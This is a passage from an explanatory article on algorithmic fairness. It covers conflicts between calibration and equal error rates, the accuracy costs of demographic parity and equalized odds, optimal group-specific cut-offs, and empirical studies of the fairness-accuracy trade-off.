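| True positive rate | 51% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 21% |

The main difficulty is usually making flags in the lower-risk group reliable enough. In group L, the odds before flagging are 3:7, so the true positive rate must be at least 7/3 times the false positive rate for at least half the flags to be correct. This is easier with better data and harder with very high or very low cut-offs. At the extremes, the only solution is to flag nobody or everybody.

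The solution has drawbacks. If the institution knows everyone's true risk, it can reach these rates in group L by flagging people with risks above 0.42. In group H it has to discard information and leave more than a quarter of the people with risks above 0.5 unflagged, and accuracy there falls from 75% to 65%. The predictive values also remain unequal, and the error rates match only at the intended cut-off. A user who chose 0.6 instead would flag the same people in group H and nobody in group L.

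The method therefore moves the difference in treatment from the cut-off to the scores. People with the same true risk can still get different decisions because of their group, as they would with separate cut-offs. The method may still be useful when a lender or judge insists on a single cut-off. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied it to COMPAS, it removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

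### Keeping calibration by withholding information

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, require the scores to be calibrated and to satisfy only one error-rate constraint. They define the error rates directly from the scores. The false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people whose true label is positive, and the false positive rate is the average score of people whose true label is negative.

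Suppose truly positive people average 0.70 in a group with a base rate of 40%, and 0.80 in a group with a base rate of 50%. Truly negative people average 0.20 in both. The false negative rates are 30% and 20%. To equalize them, the method chooses people at random from the second group and replaces their scores with 0.50, the group's base rate. The share it needs to choose is:

(0.30 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 1/3

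The method gives randomly chosen people in the second group the base rate as their score. The share chosen is the gap in false negative rates divided by how far the second group's rate would rise if everyone in it got the base rate. The scores stay calibrated because half of the people chosen are truly positive, which matches the base rate. The average score for truly positive people in the second group falls to 0.70, as intended, but the average for truly negative people rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which creates a gap in false positive rates.

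Pleiss and colleagues themselves point out that nobody in the first group gains from this, and that a coin toss decides whose information the model ignores. They also prove that no other method can make fewer errors under the same constraints if the original scores were the best available. For a given base rate, the false negative rate of a calibrated score determines its false positive rate, so every solution has the same two error rates. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes replacing the coin toss with a budget for how much information the model uses about each group.

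Sometimes there is no solution. With the perfectly informed scores from the previous section, truly positive people average 0.67 in group H and 0.40 in group L. Even if everyone in group H received the base rate as their score, that group's average would fall only to 0.50, still above 0.40. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalize false positive rates in COMPAS, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be less informative than a constant.

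In their other experiments, equalizing false negative rates between men and women in income predictions widened the gap in false positive rates. Only the predictions for a heart disease dataset needed little change. Middle-aged and older adults already had nearly equal weighted sums of the two error rates, with a missed case counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to relax both.

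### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

If one of the conflicting metrics has nothing to do with fairness, giving it up does not make a model less fair. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that equality of false positive rates is such a metric.

Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But the share of A papers that wrongly get a B is 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2.

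A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that the student has no reason to wish to have been in section 1, where the teacher would have graded the paper by the same standard. If nobody has a reason to prefer another group's treatment, nobody can complain that the difference between the groups is unfair. Even if the teacher graded section 1 more harshly, so that only 75% of its Bs were correct, section 2 would still have the higher false positive rate.

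The argument depends on which risk matters. The chance that a paper that got a B was misgraded is 20% in both sections, but the chance that a paper that deserved an A was misgraded is 10% in one section and 40% in the other. Long thinks the first risk is the relevant one because the teacher has to decide without knowing what each paper deserves. A defender of equal error rates would start from the second because it describes what happens to people who did nothing to deserve the bad outcome.

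Long also points out that equal false positive rates can require the wrong changes. Suppose a programme gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Because Black defendants have a higher base rate in the COMPAS data, equalizing the false positive rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them than for white defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

False positive rates can still matter indirectly. If many people in a neighbourhood are in jail without good reason, each further mistake may do more damage there. Long would therefore set a higher threshold for detention where mistakes do more harm.

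Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a coin example to make a broader case against statistical metrics. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other algorithm could predict better.

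Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
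| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, calibration within groups. If it is perfectly fair, as it seems to be, none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness. A violation may still be evidence of a problem, such as a model's reliance on a stand-in for race.

Unlike room assignment in Hedden's coin example, race and sex affect people's circumstances and often what the data record about them. Hedden accepts this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (2022) responds that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coin example shows that a gap alone can't prove a model unfair, but not that an institution may ignore a gap that harms people.

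### When calibration matters and when errors matter

Calibration was the only metric that the coin example did not rule out, but Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that even calibration is necessary for fairness only in some situations. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, and in the cases they consider, a practice wrongfully discriminates only if it leaves one group worse off than another.

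In one of their examples, a film service tells users how likely they are to enjoy a film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one −1, and not watching 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men will usually choose worse films and be worse off. Equal error rates would not prevent this. Suppose the service wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but men have a 10% chance of enjoying each of these films and women have a 40% chance. Men would then lose 0.8 per film on average, and women 0.2.

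In their other example, a judge decides on parole, and the harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. With equal error rates, men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm. The judge's "high risk" and "low risk" labels are then not equally reliable for both sexes, but Loi and Heitz see no discrimination because neither sex is worse off.

This result depends on averaging the harm over people who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone could give a different result. Suppose 20% of the people who would not reoffend in each group are wrongly kept in prison. If these people make up 50% of one group and 70% of the other, the harm falls on 10% of the first group and 14% of the second. The example also concerns the two labels, and the detailed scores behind them can stay calibrated if the judge uses a different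 cut-off for each sex.

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) instead weaken calibration to a criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning can hold alongside equalized odds when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ.

### Choosing a metric for a decision

These arguments favour starting with the decision and asking whom its mistakes harm. In detention decisions, a false positive means jail for someone who would not have reoffended, so a gap in false positive rates between groups is a serious concern. Calibration matters too, because without it a judge who reads the same score as the same risk will be too harsh on one group. If detaining someone who would not have reoffended is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, and correct decisions do no harm, Long's formula gives a detention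 threshold of 4/(4 + 1), or a risk of 80%. The threshold could differ between groups if detention harmed one of them more, but not simply because their base rates differ.

In screening for disease or choosing pupils for extra tutoring, the worst mistake is usually to miss someone who needs help, so equal opportunity fits these decisions well. Bell and colleagues suggest that a school might also want to select equal shares of privileged and underprivileged pupils. As in the earlier example, combining the two requirements would cause more false alarms in the group with less need.

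Lending is harder because mistakes in both directions can hurt the borrower. If repayment is the positive outcome, equal opportunity gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in each group. But a loan may leave someone who can't repay it worse off, so approving more people isn't always better for them. Calibrated scores also remove one reason for a profit-seeking lender to treat groups differently. Reich and Vijaykumar designed their method partly for this case. In their lending data, it increased both the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chance of a loan compared with leaving out the sensitive attribute.

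Measuring benefits directly still requires a choice between metrics. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows that metrics based on how much each group gains can also conflict if they scale those gains differently.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

A model that passes every fairness metric an institution tests can still fail another. Matsui Smola and Smola call this result, mentioned in the previous section, the Pokémon theorem. An institution therefore can't avoid choosing between metrics by testing many and accepting a model that passes them all.

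The proof is geometric. Many metrics compare the groups' averages of some function. The selection rate, for example, is the average of a function that equals 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, with different distributions always at different points. The arrow from one point to the other represents the whole difference between the groups.

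Each metric corresponds to a direction in this space, and its gap measures how far the arrow extends in that direction. If the model passes every metric on the checklist, all of those gaps are zero, which means the arrow is at right angles to all of those directions. The arrow still has some length because the groups differ, so a metric that points along it must show a gap. Adding that metric to the checklist doesn't help, since the same argument applies to any longer checklist that the model passes while the groups' data still differ.

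For example, everyone in one group of patients might be 60, while half of another group are 40 and half are 80. The two groups have the same average age but different shares of patients over 70.

Matsui Smola and Smola also measured how much of the difference between groups remained after they applied the checks that capture the most variation in the data. For Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, the remainder was too small to measure after two checks. These checks were not the usual fairness metrics, so the result doesn't mean that any two of those metrics would have the same effect.

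Replacing the data with features that hide group membership doesn't avoid the conflict either, since useful features can't guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola work out how much unfairness such features must allow. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound becomes:

selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

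Here the larger error-rate gap is the greater of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a model whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 50 points must have gaps that add up to at least 10 points. In tests of three existing feature-learning methods on income and COMPAS data, most results fell well short of the best trade-off the bound allows.

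The theorem does not show that every model is unfair. Because the two rooms of coins have different distributions, some metric must differ between them, even though the algorithm applies the same appropriate standard to everyone. Some limited guarantees also remain possible. If an institution cares only about the averages of ten recorded features and of their weighted sums, ten checks are enough.

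## The least accuracy a fairness constraint can cost

After choosing a metric, an institution must decide how strictly to enforce it, which depends partly on how many extra mistakes the model will make as a result. Better methods can avoid some of these mistakes, but the base rates and how well the model can predict determine how many are unavoidable. The calculations below assume a single population and labels that record the outcome correctly.

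### A bound from the base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. This holds even when the labels could be predicted perfectly without the constraint.

The proof takes a few lines. False positives push a group's selection rate above its base rate, and false negatives push it below. The distance between the two rates is therefore the difference between the share of false positives and the share of false negatives, both counted out of the whole group. The error rate is the sum of these shares, which can't be smaller than their difference, so in each group:

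error rate ≥ |selection rate − base rate|

Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate, *q*. Adding the inequalities for groups H and L gives:

errorₕ + errorₗ ≥ |*p*ₕ − *q*| + |*q* − *p*ₗ| ≥ |*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ|

The last step holds because going from one base rate to the other by way of *q* can't be shorter than going directly.

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least 10%, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. A predictor can reach 90% by selecting 40% of each group, with a 10% error rate in both, or by selecting 30% of each group, with all its errors in group H.

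Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound does not depend on group size. If group L made up a tenth of the population, the institution could select 50% of each group and be 98% accurate overall, but one in five decisions about group L would be wrong.

Allowing selection rates to differ between groups lowers the bound by the size of the allowed difference. If they may differ by 5 percentage points, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 15%, and the perfect predictor, once adjusted to meet this limit, can still be 92.5% accurate.

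This bound is a minimum on all errors, including those that would occur without the fairness constraint. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no constraint, the perfectly informed score from the earlier sections has error rates of 25% in group H and 28% in group L. These add up to 53%, well above the bound of 20%, so we can't use the bound to determine whether demographic parity would add any errors.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment has the same limitation. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31% for men and 11% for women. Training penalised the network when a second network could infer people's sex from the first one's internal features. With a moderate penalty, the selection gap fell from 19 points to 3, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large narrowed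 the gap by another 0.4 points and raised the error rate to 20.1%. That is about halfway between the original error rate and that of a model that predicts a low income for everybody, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The bound doesn't show whether a better method could have narrowed the gap as much with fewer errors.

### Equalized odds and unequal predictability

Equalized odds does not reduce the accuracy of a perfect predictor. How much accuracy an imperfect predictor loses depends on whether it predicts the outcome equally well in each group.

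An ROC curve plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. If one group's curve lies below the other's, both groups can only reach points on or below the lower curve. The institution then has to make worse decisions than it could about the group it predicts better, usually by randomizing some of them. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the model must classify everyone as badly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict.

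In the example, group L's curve lies below group H's. To catch 61% of truly positive people, the institution needs a false positive rate of 14% in group H and 27% in group L. The most accurate point that both groups can reach has a true positive rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 25%. Overall accuracy there is 68.0%, compared with 73.3% without a constraint. Most of the loss falls on group H, whose accuracy drops from 75% to 66%, while group L's drops from 72% to 70%.

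Equal opportunity usually reduces accuracy less than equalized odds does, because it lets false positive rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues compared the metrics on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using four racial groups and a hypothetical lender that profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They expressed the lender's profit under each metric as a share of the profit it could earn if it set a separate cut-off for each group with no fairness constraint.

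| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy more than enforcing any of the other metrics for this lender. In the two-group example, it reduces accuracy much less than enforcing equalized odds does, so the ranking depends on the data.

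### The best cut-offs under demographic parity

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the most accurate decision rule for any tolerated gap between groups, whereas earlier work had dealt with exact fairness. If the institution may use the sensitive attribute, the most accurate rule under demographic parity applies a separate cut-off to each group.

To derive it, suppose the institution knows each person's probability η of being truly positive. Suppose also that group H has the higher selection rate, and that the institution will give up λ points of accuracy to narrow the gap between the groups' rates by one point. It can then consider each person in turn.

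Flagging someone is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and not flagging them is a mistake with probability η. A flag therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. It also changes the gap. One more flag raises group H's selection rate by 1 divided by the number of people in the group, which on the same scale is 1/πₕ, where πₕ is the group's share of the population. So flagging a member of group H is worthwhile only if 1 − 2η + λ/πₕ is negative, which means:

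η > 1/2 + λ/(2πₕ)

A flag in group L narrows the gap, so the sign changes:

η > 1/2 − λ/(2πₗ)

These cut-offs minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap. Any other rule with the same gap therefore makes at least as many errors. The institution can start with λ = 0, where both cut-offs are 1/2, and raise λ until the gap is small enough.

The smaller group's cut-off moves further because the group shares are in the denominators, as Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) observe in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*. A single flag changes a small group's selection rate more, so the institution needs to change fewer decisions in that group. Menon and Williamson's version also allows false positives and false negatives to be weighted differently, in which case both cut-offs move from a different starting value.

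For equal opportunity, flagging a person affects the gap only if that person is truly positive. When group H has the higher true positive rate, the same reasoning gives a cut-off of 1/(2 − λ/π₁ₕ) for group H and 1/(2 + λ/π₁ₗ) for group L. Here π₁ₕ is the share of the whole population who belong to group H and are truly positive, and π₁ₗ is the same for group L.

### What parity costs in the two-group example

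Groups H and L are the same size, so the cut-offs under demographic parity are 0.5 + λ for group H and 0.5 − λ for group L. Probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group H and from 0 to 0.6 in group L, so the institution flags a share 0.5 − λ of group H and (0.1 + λ)/0.6 of group L. These shares are equal when λ is 0.125, which gives cut-offs of 0.625 and 0.375 and a selection rate of 37.5% in both groups.

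| Selection gap (points) | Cut-off, group H | Cut-off, group L | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 73.33% |
| 25.0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 73.20% |
| 16.7 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 72.81% |
| 8.3 | 0.594 | 0.406 | 72.16% |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 71.25% |

These rows are points on the Pareto frontier. Closing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 2.08 percentage points, and closing half of it lowers accuracy by 0.52 points, a quarter as much.

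The first small shifts in the cut-offs reduce accuracy only slightly because they affect people whose probability of the outcome is close to 0.5. Not flagging someone with a probability of 0.51 adds only 0.02 expected mistakes, compared with 0.24 for someone with a probability of 0.62. Moving the cut-offs twice as far changes twice as many decisions, and each changed decision adds twice as many expected mistakes on average.

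Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the frontier bends this way in general, for demographic parity and for several metrics based on error rates, so each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The frontier can also be a straight line. A perfect predictor has nobody near the cut-off, so in this example it loses half a point of accuracy for every point of the gap it closes. It loses 10 points in total under demographic parity, nearly five times as much as the imperfect model. Under equalized odds, the perfect predictor loses no accuracy and the imperfect model loses 5.4 points.

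Minimizing the loss of accuracy also requires moving both cut-offs. The previous sections reached demographic parity by lowering only group L's cut-off, to 0.3, which gives an accuracy of 70.0%. Reaching it by raising only group H's cut-off, to 0.83, gives 67.8%.

The fairness constraint lowers accuracy by 1.6 points in group H and 2.6 points in group L. If group L were only a fifth of the population, the best cut-offs would be 0.54 and 0.33. The overall loss would shrink to 1.2 points, but group L's accuracy would fall by 5.0 points and group H's by 0.2. An institution that reports only overall accuracy would miss this difference between the groups.

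At the parity cut-offs, the true positive rate is 61% in both groups, so the decisions also satisfy equal opportunity. The rates are equal because the example sets group L's probabilities to 0.6 times group H's. Any cut-offs that select the same share of both groups therefore also select the same share of the truly positive people in each. With most real data, the true positive rates would differ. The false positive rate is 14% in group H and 27% in group L, and 81% of the people flagged in group H are truly positive, compared with only 49% in group L.

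### When the best rule passes over the likeliest cases

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible decision rule and found that the frontier includes upper cut-offs under some fairness metrics. With an upper cut-off, the institution selects people whose probabilities are below the cut-off and passes over those above it, whereas the best rules so far have always flagged the people with the highest probabilities in each group. This can happen when the metric compares how much each group gains or loses from the decisions, but it never happens under demographic parity.

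One of their metrics would suit a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. Treatment is worth 1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, so a patient with probability *p* of being sick gains 2*p* − 1 on average. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, for an average gain of 1.5*p* − 0.5. Fairness means the average benefit to patients is the same in both groups.

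Without the constraint, the decision-maker treats everyone whose probability is above 1/3. To equalise the benefits, it can raise the cut-off in the worse-off group, sparing patients whom the treatment would probably harm. It can also make the better-off group worse off, and it loses least by treating more of that group's healthy members. At one point on the frontier in Wilms and Heitz's simulation, the decision-maker uses a cut-off of 0.42 in one group and treats everyone in the other.

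After that, the decision-maker has to withhold treatment from the better-off group. It starts with the patients most likely to be sick, because it loses 1 for each unit of benefit removed when it leaves out a patient who is certainly sick, but 1.25 when the patient has a 0.75 probability of being sick. Most of the frontier in this simulation consists of rules like this, including the point where the benefits are exactly equal.

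Few doctors would accept such a rule, and withholding treatment from these patients helps nobody in the other group. The problem arises because the metric improves as much when the better-off group is harmed as when the worse-off group is helped. If the goal were to raise the average benefit of the worse-off group, which Wilms and Heitz's theorem also allows, the decision-maker would have no reason to withhold treatment. A rule on the Pareto frontier is therefore not necessarily acceptable.

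Their theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which constrains two rates.

### Estimating the frontier from data

Wilms and Heitz show that the position of the frontier depends only on how people's true probabilities are distributed within each group, which is why the two-group example needed no features. Institutions don't know anyone's true probability, but they may be able to estimate these distributions well even if they can't predict individual outcomes reliably.

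*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier from a list of group memberships and soft labels. A soft label is the probability that a case is positive, such as the share of annotators who labelled an image positive.

The method uses part of the list to estimate the groups' population shares, which determine the cut-offs for any value of λ. It then applies these cut-offs to the rest of the list and adds up the expected mistakes. Someone with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 expected mistakes if flagged and 0.7 if not. The method also calculates the fairness gap from these cases, and it searches over λ to trace the curve. For demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's population share, because at that value neither cut-off lies strictly between 0 and 1.

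Sharma and colleagues tested this on simulated data, on images with labels from many annotators, and on the Adult dataset. Their frontier had lower error rates than three existing methods for training or adjusting fair models. A fourth method often produced an even lower curve, which they attribute to its optimising a different lower bound.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the soft labels. For the Adult dataset, these came from a logistic regression, so the curve reflects that model's probabilities, and a model with better features might perform better than the curve indicates. Small groups can also require much more data, because the sample size that guarantees accurate cut-offs under demographic parity can grow with the inverse fourth power of a group's population share. At the same λ, a group that makes up 10% of the population may require 625 times as much data as one that makes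 up 50%.

The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues describes three ways to build a model that aims for the frontier, one for each stage at which an institution can intervene. The institution can resample the training data so that each combination of group and label appears in the right proportion, weight mistakes differently in each group during training, or estimate the probabilities first and then search for the right λ.

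An institution that adjusts the cut-offs after training can change the allowed gap later, for example if a regulator demands a smaller one, just by recalculating λ. Hardt and colleagues proved that no other way of meeting equalized odds or equal opportunity is more accurate if the original score is the best possible, but real scores aren't. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that later adjustment often loses more accuracy than training with the constraint. They found that relaxing the constraint recovers more accuracy for the same increase in the gap when more people lie near the cut-offs of the fairest version, so they trained a model to place people there. On real datasets, adjusting this model's cut-offs worked about as well as retraining for every new gap, and sometimes better.

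### The objection to group-specific cut-offs

Suppose a flag is a job offer and the probabilities are chances of success. If the cut-off is 0.375 for group L and 0.625 for group H, an applicant from group L with a 45% chance gets an offer, and an applicant from group H with a 55% chance doesn't. The applicant from group H can complain that they were rejected only because of their group. The complaint is about individual treatment, so the fact that the rule is the most accurate one under demographic parity doesn't answer it.

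Hardt and colleagues defend this kind of adjustment, in their case for equalized odds, because it shifts the burden of uncertainty from the group to the institution. When a model predicts poorly for a group, the burden usually falls on qualified members who are turned down. If the institution has to equalise the error rates, it bears the loss from poor predictions itself and has a reason to collect better data. This defence is weaker for demographic parity, because better predictions don't remove the conflict between that metric and accuracy.

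Hardt and colleagues also show that no one can tell from statistics alone whether an adjustment removes discrimination or introduces it. They construct two scenarios with the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups, the most accurate score and the score that satisfies equalized odds. In the first, the most accurate score combines an applicant's record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and the score that satisfies equalized odds drops the stand-in. In the second, the most accurate score is based only on wealth, which determines the chance of repayment whatever a person's race, and the score that satisfies equalized odds has to add an adjustment for race.

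An institution could respond to the objection by forbidding the model to use the sensitive attribute. But Menon and Williamson also derived the best rule for this case, and it still depends on group membership indirectly. Let *r* be the probability, judging by a person's features, that they belong to group H. With groups of equal size, the cut-off for that person is:

1/2 + λ(2*r* − 1)

If the features identify the group with certainty, *r* is 1 or 0 and the formula reduces to the group-specific cut-offs. If they predict it only partly, people whose features are typical of group H face a higher cut-off, whichever group they belong to. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar individual cut-offs for several sensitive attributes at once.

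Relying on stand-ins for the attribute can be worse than using it openly. Suppose the institution in the two-group example sees only each person's probability. Nobody in group L has a probability above 0.6, so anyone above that must belong to group H. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity is then to flag people between 0.41 and 0.6 and those above 0.87, but not those between 0.6 and 0.87. This lowers accuracy by 7.5 points instead of 2.1. It also gives an offer to someone with a 45% chance while turning down someone with an 80% chance. The sharp limit at 0.6 exaggerates the effect, but any rule that has to work through stand-ins will make some decisions like this.

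Training can produce rules with different cut-offs for different groups without anyone intending it. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing algorithm, which balances accuracy against the selection gap, on the Adult dataset without giving it access to the sensitive attribute. They sorted people by their estimated probability of a high income and checked what share of each group the algorithm selected at each level. When the algorithm aimed only for accuracy, the groups had the same blurred cut-off. When it reduced the gap to 5 points, its decisions approximated a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other. Wilms and Heitz call this anecdotal because it concerns one algorithm and one dataset. Menon and Williamson's formula gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere, provided the features carry enough information about the group.

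### Less discriminatory alternatives

The frontier is also relevant to discrimination law. Wilms and Heitz note that the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality, and that there is a legal obligation to search for less discriminatory alternatives. An estimated frontier shows how much less discriminatory an alternative could be.

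For example, a firm's model might be 72% accurate in the two-group population, with a selection gap of 25 points. According to the frontier, the firm could have cut the gap to less than 7 points with the same accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the firm than it looks, because the rule with the smaller gap uses group-specific cut-offs, which Wilms and Heitz acknowledge may be illegal in practice. If the firm may use only the probabilities, the smallest gap it can reach at 72% accuracy is about 23 points, so its model is already close to the limit. A court or regulator that compares a model with the frontier therefore has to know which rules the frontier includes.

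Excluding the sensitive attribute from the model doesn't settle the legal question either. If group-specific cut-offs count as discrimination, a model that learns to approximate them from other features may too. Wilms and Heitz leave open whether such a model should count, and how that would affect the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

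## Why measured accuracy costs are often small, and what they leave out

In experiments, closing a fairness gap often lowers accuracy very little. This fits the theoretical frontier, where the first reductions in the gap usually lower accuracy the least. But researchers usually measure accuracy as an average over everyone, against whatever labels they have. A small average loss can hide worse results for one group, and if the labels are biased, a fairness constraint that lowers measured accuracy may raise true accuracy.

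### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of cases. In each, a model ranks the cases by risk and the organisation acts on those at the top. The researchers worked with government agencies on three of the problems and built the fourth from public data.

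| Problem | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for school pupils in San Salvador | Not returning next year | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade and others |
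| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and richer schools |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as the positive predictive value among the selected cases, and fairness as the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. The gaps were large at first. In Kansas, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. They then chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the rates while selecting the same number of cases, and tested the cut-offs on a later period. The gaps shrank substantially in all four problems. The predictive value changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any problem, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

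With only 5 to 10 test periods per problem, a lack of significance would mean little by itself. But a change of 1 point is small compared with the models' gain over the base rate. Their predictive value was roughly twice that rate in three of the problems and more than four times in Kansas.

The list's fixed size helps explain why accuracy falls so little. Suppose the last white person on the Kansas list has a 52% risk and the first Black person left off has a 48% risk. Swapping them loses 0.04 correct selections on average. On a list of 500, 50 such swaps would lose two correct selections, lowering predictive value by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that few swaps are needed because truly positive people are common on both sides of a high cut-off.

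The lists were also short compared with the need. In San Salvador, there are 10,000 places for about 300,000 pupils a year. About half of the places go to pupils who would drop out, so they reach only about 7% of future dropouts. When true positive rates are this low, moving a modest number of places can close a large relative gap between groups.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger accuracy losses where a programme has more places or where the model predicts much worse for one group. They did not test these explanations directly, although in Kansas the loss stayed negligible at every list length they tried. A more complicated method that used the best model for each group did no better. It was less reliable at closing the gap for Hispanic people, who made up 11% of the Kansas data, probably because the best model for a small group is hard to identify.

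### Comparing fairness methods on equal terms

Some of the accuracy loss in experiments comes from using a method to enforce a fairness constraint that loses more accuracy than a better method would. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets to find out which methods lose the least accuracy. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey and one from a survey of medical spending. The models covered 20 combinations, each pairing a learning algorithm with either a fairness method or none.

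Earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two flaws. Researchers often compared methods that allowed a small gap between groups with cut-off adjustments that allowed none. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one could look better only because its scores were more accurate.

Cruz and Hardt addressed the difference in starting points with a step they call unprocessing. For each trained model, including those trained to be fair, they chose the cut-offs for each group that gave the highest accuracy without any fairness constraint. This showed how good the model's scores were. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs to meet equalized odds with different tolerances. On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models at the same equalized odds gap, within the margin of error.

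An institution with similar data can therefore train the most accurate model it can and decide afterwards how large a gap to allow. This approach loses the least accuracy of the methods compared, but the loss isn't necessarily small. One method that transforms the features before training achieved small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy. An experiment that used only that method would have overstated the loss of accuracy due to the constraint.

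Some datasets also had hardly any gap to close. When Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and white people, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap below 10 points on four of the five census datasets, and below 1 point on two. On those two, almost any method of closing the gap would reduce accuracy only negligibly. The gap also depends on how many groups are compared. For income predictions, it was 16 points with two racial groups and 38 points with four.

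Cruz and Hardt's result is consistent with the accuracy losses that Sakata and Fukuchi noted when cut-offs are adjusted after training, because those losses depend on how good the original scores are. Cruz and Hardt think that scores for large tables of census data are likely to be close to the best possible, but they did not test images or text.

More recent benchmarks also find that simple methods are hard to beat. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets and found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialised fairness methods, though no method was best everywhere. Randomly altering the training images improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets, while methods that add a fairness penalty showed pronounced trade-offs between the two. The benchmark used different criteria to select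 the ordinary models and the fairness methods, so the comparison is not completely even. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that on tabular data, conventional fairness methods consistently outperformed methods that prompt a large language model with labelled examples.

### When the recorded labels are biased

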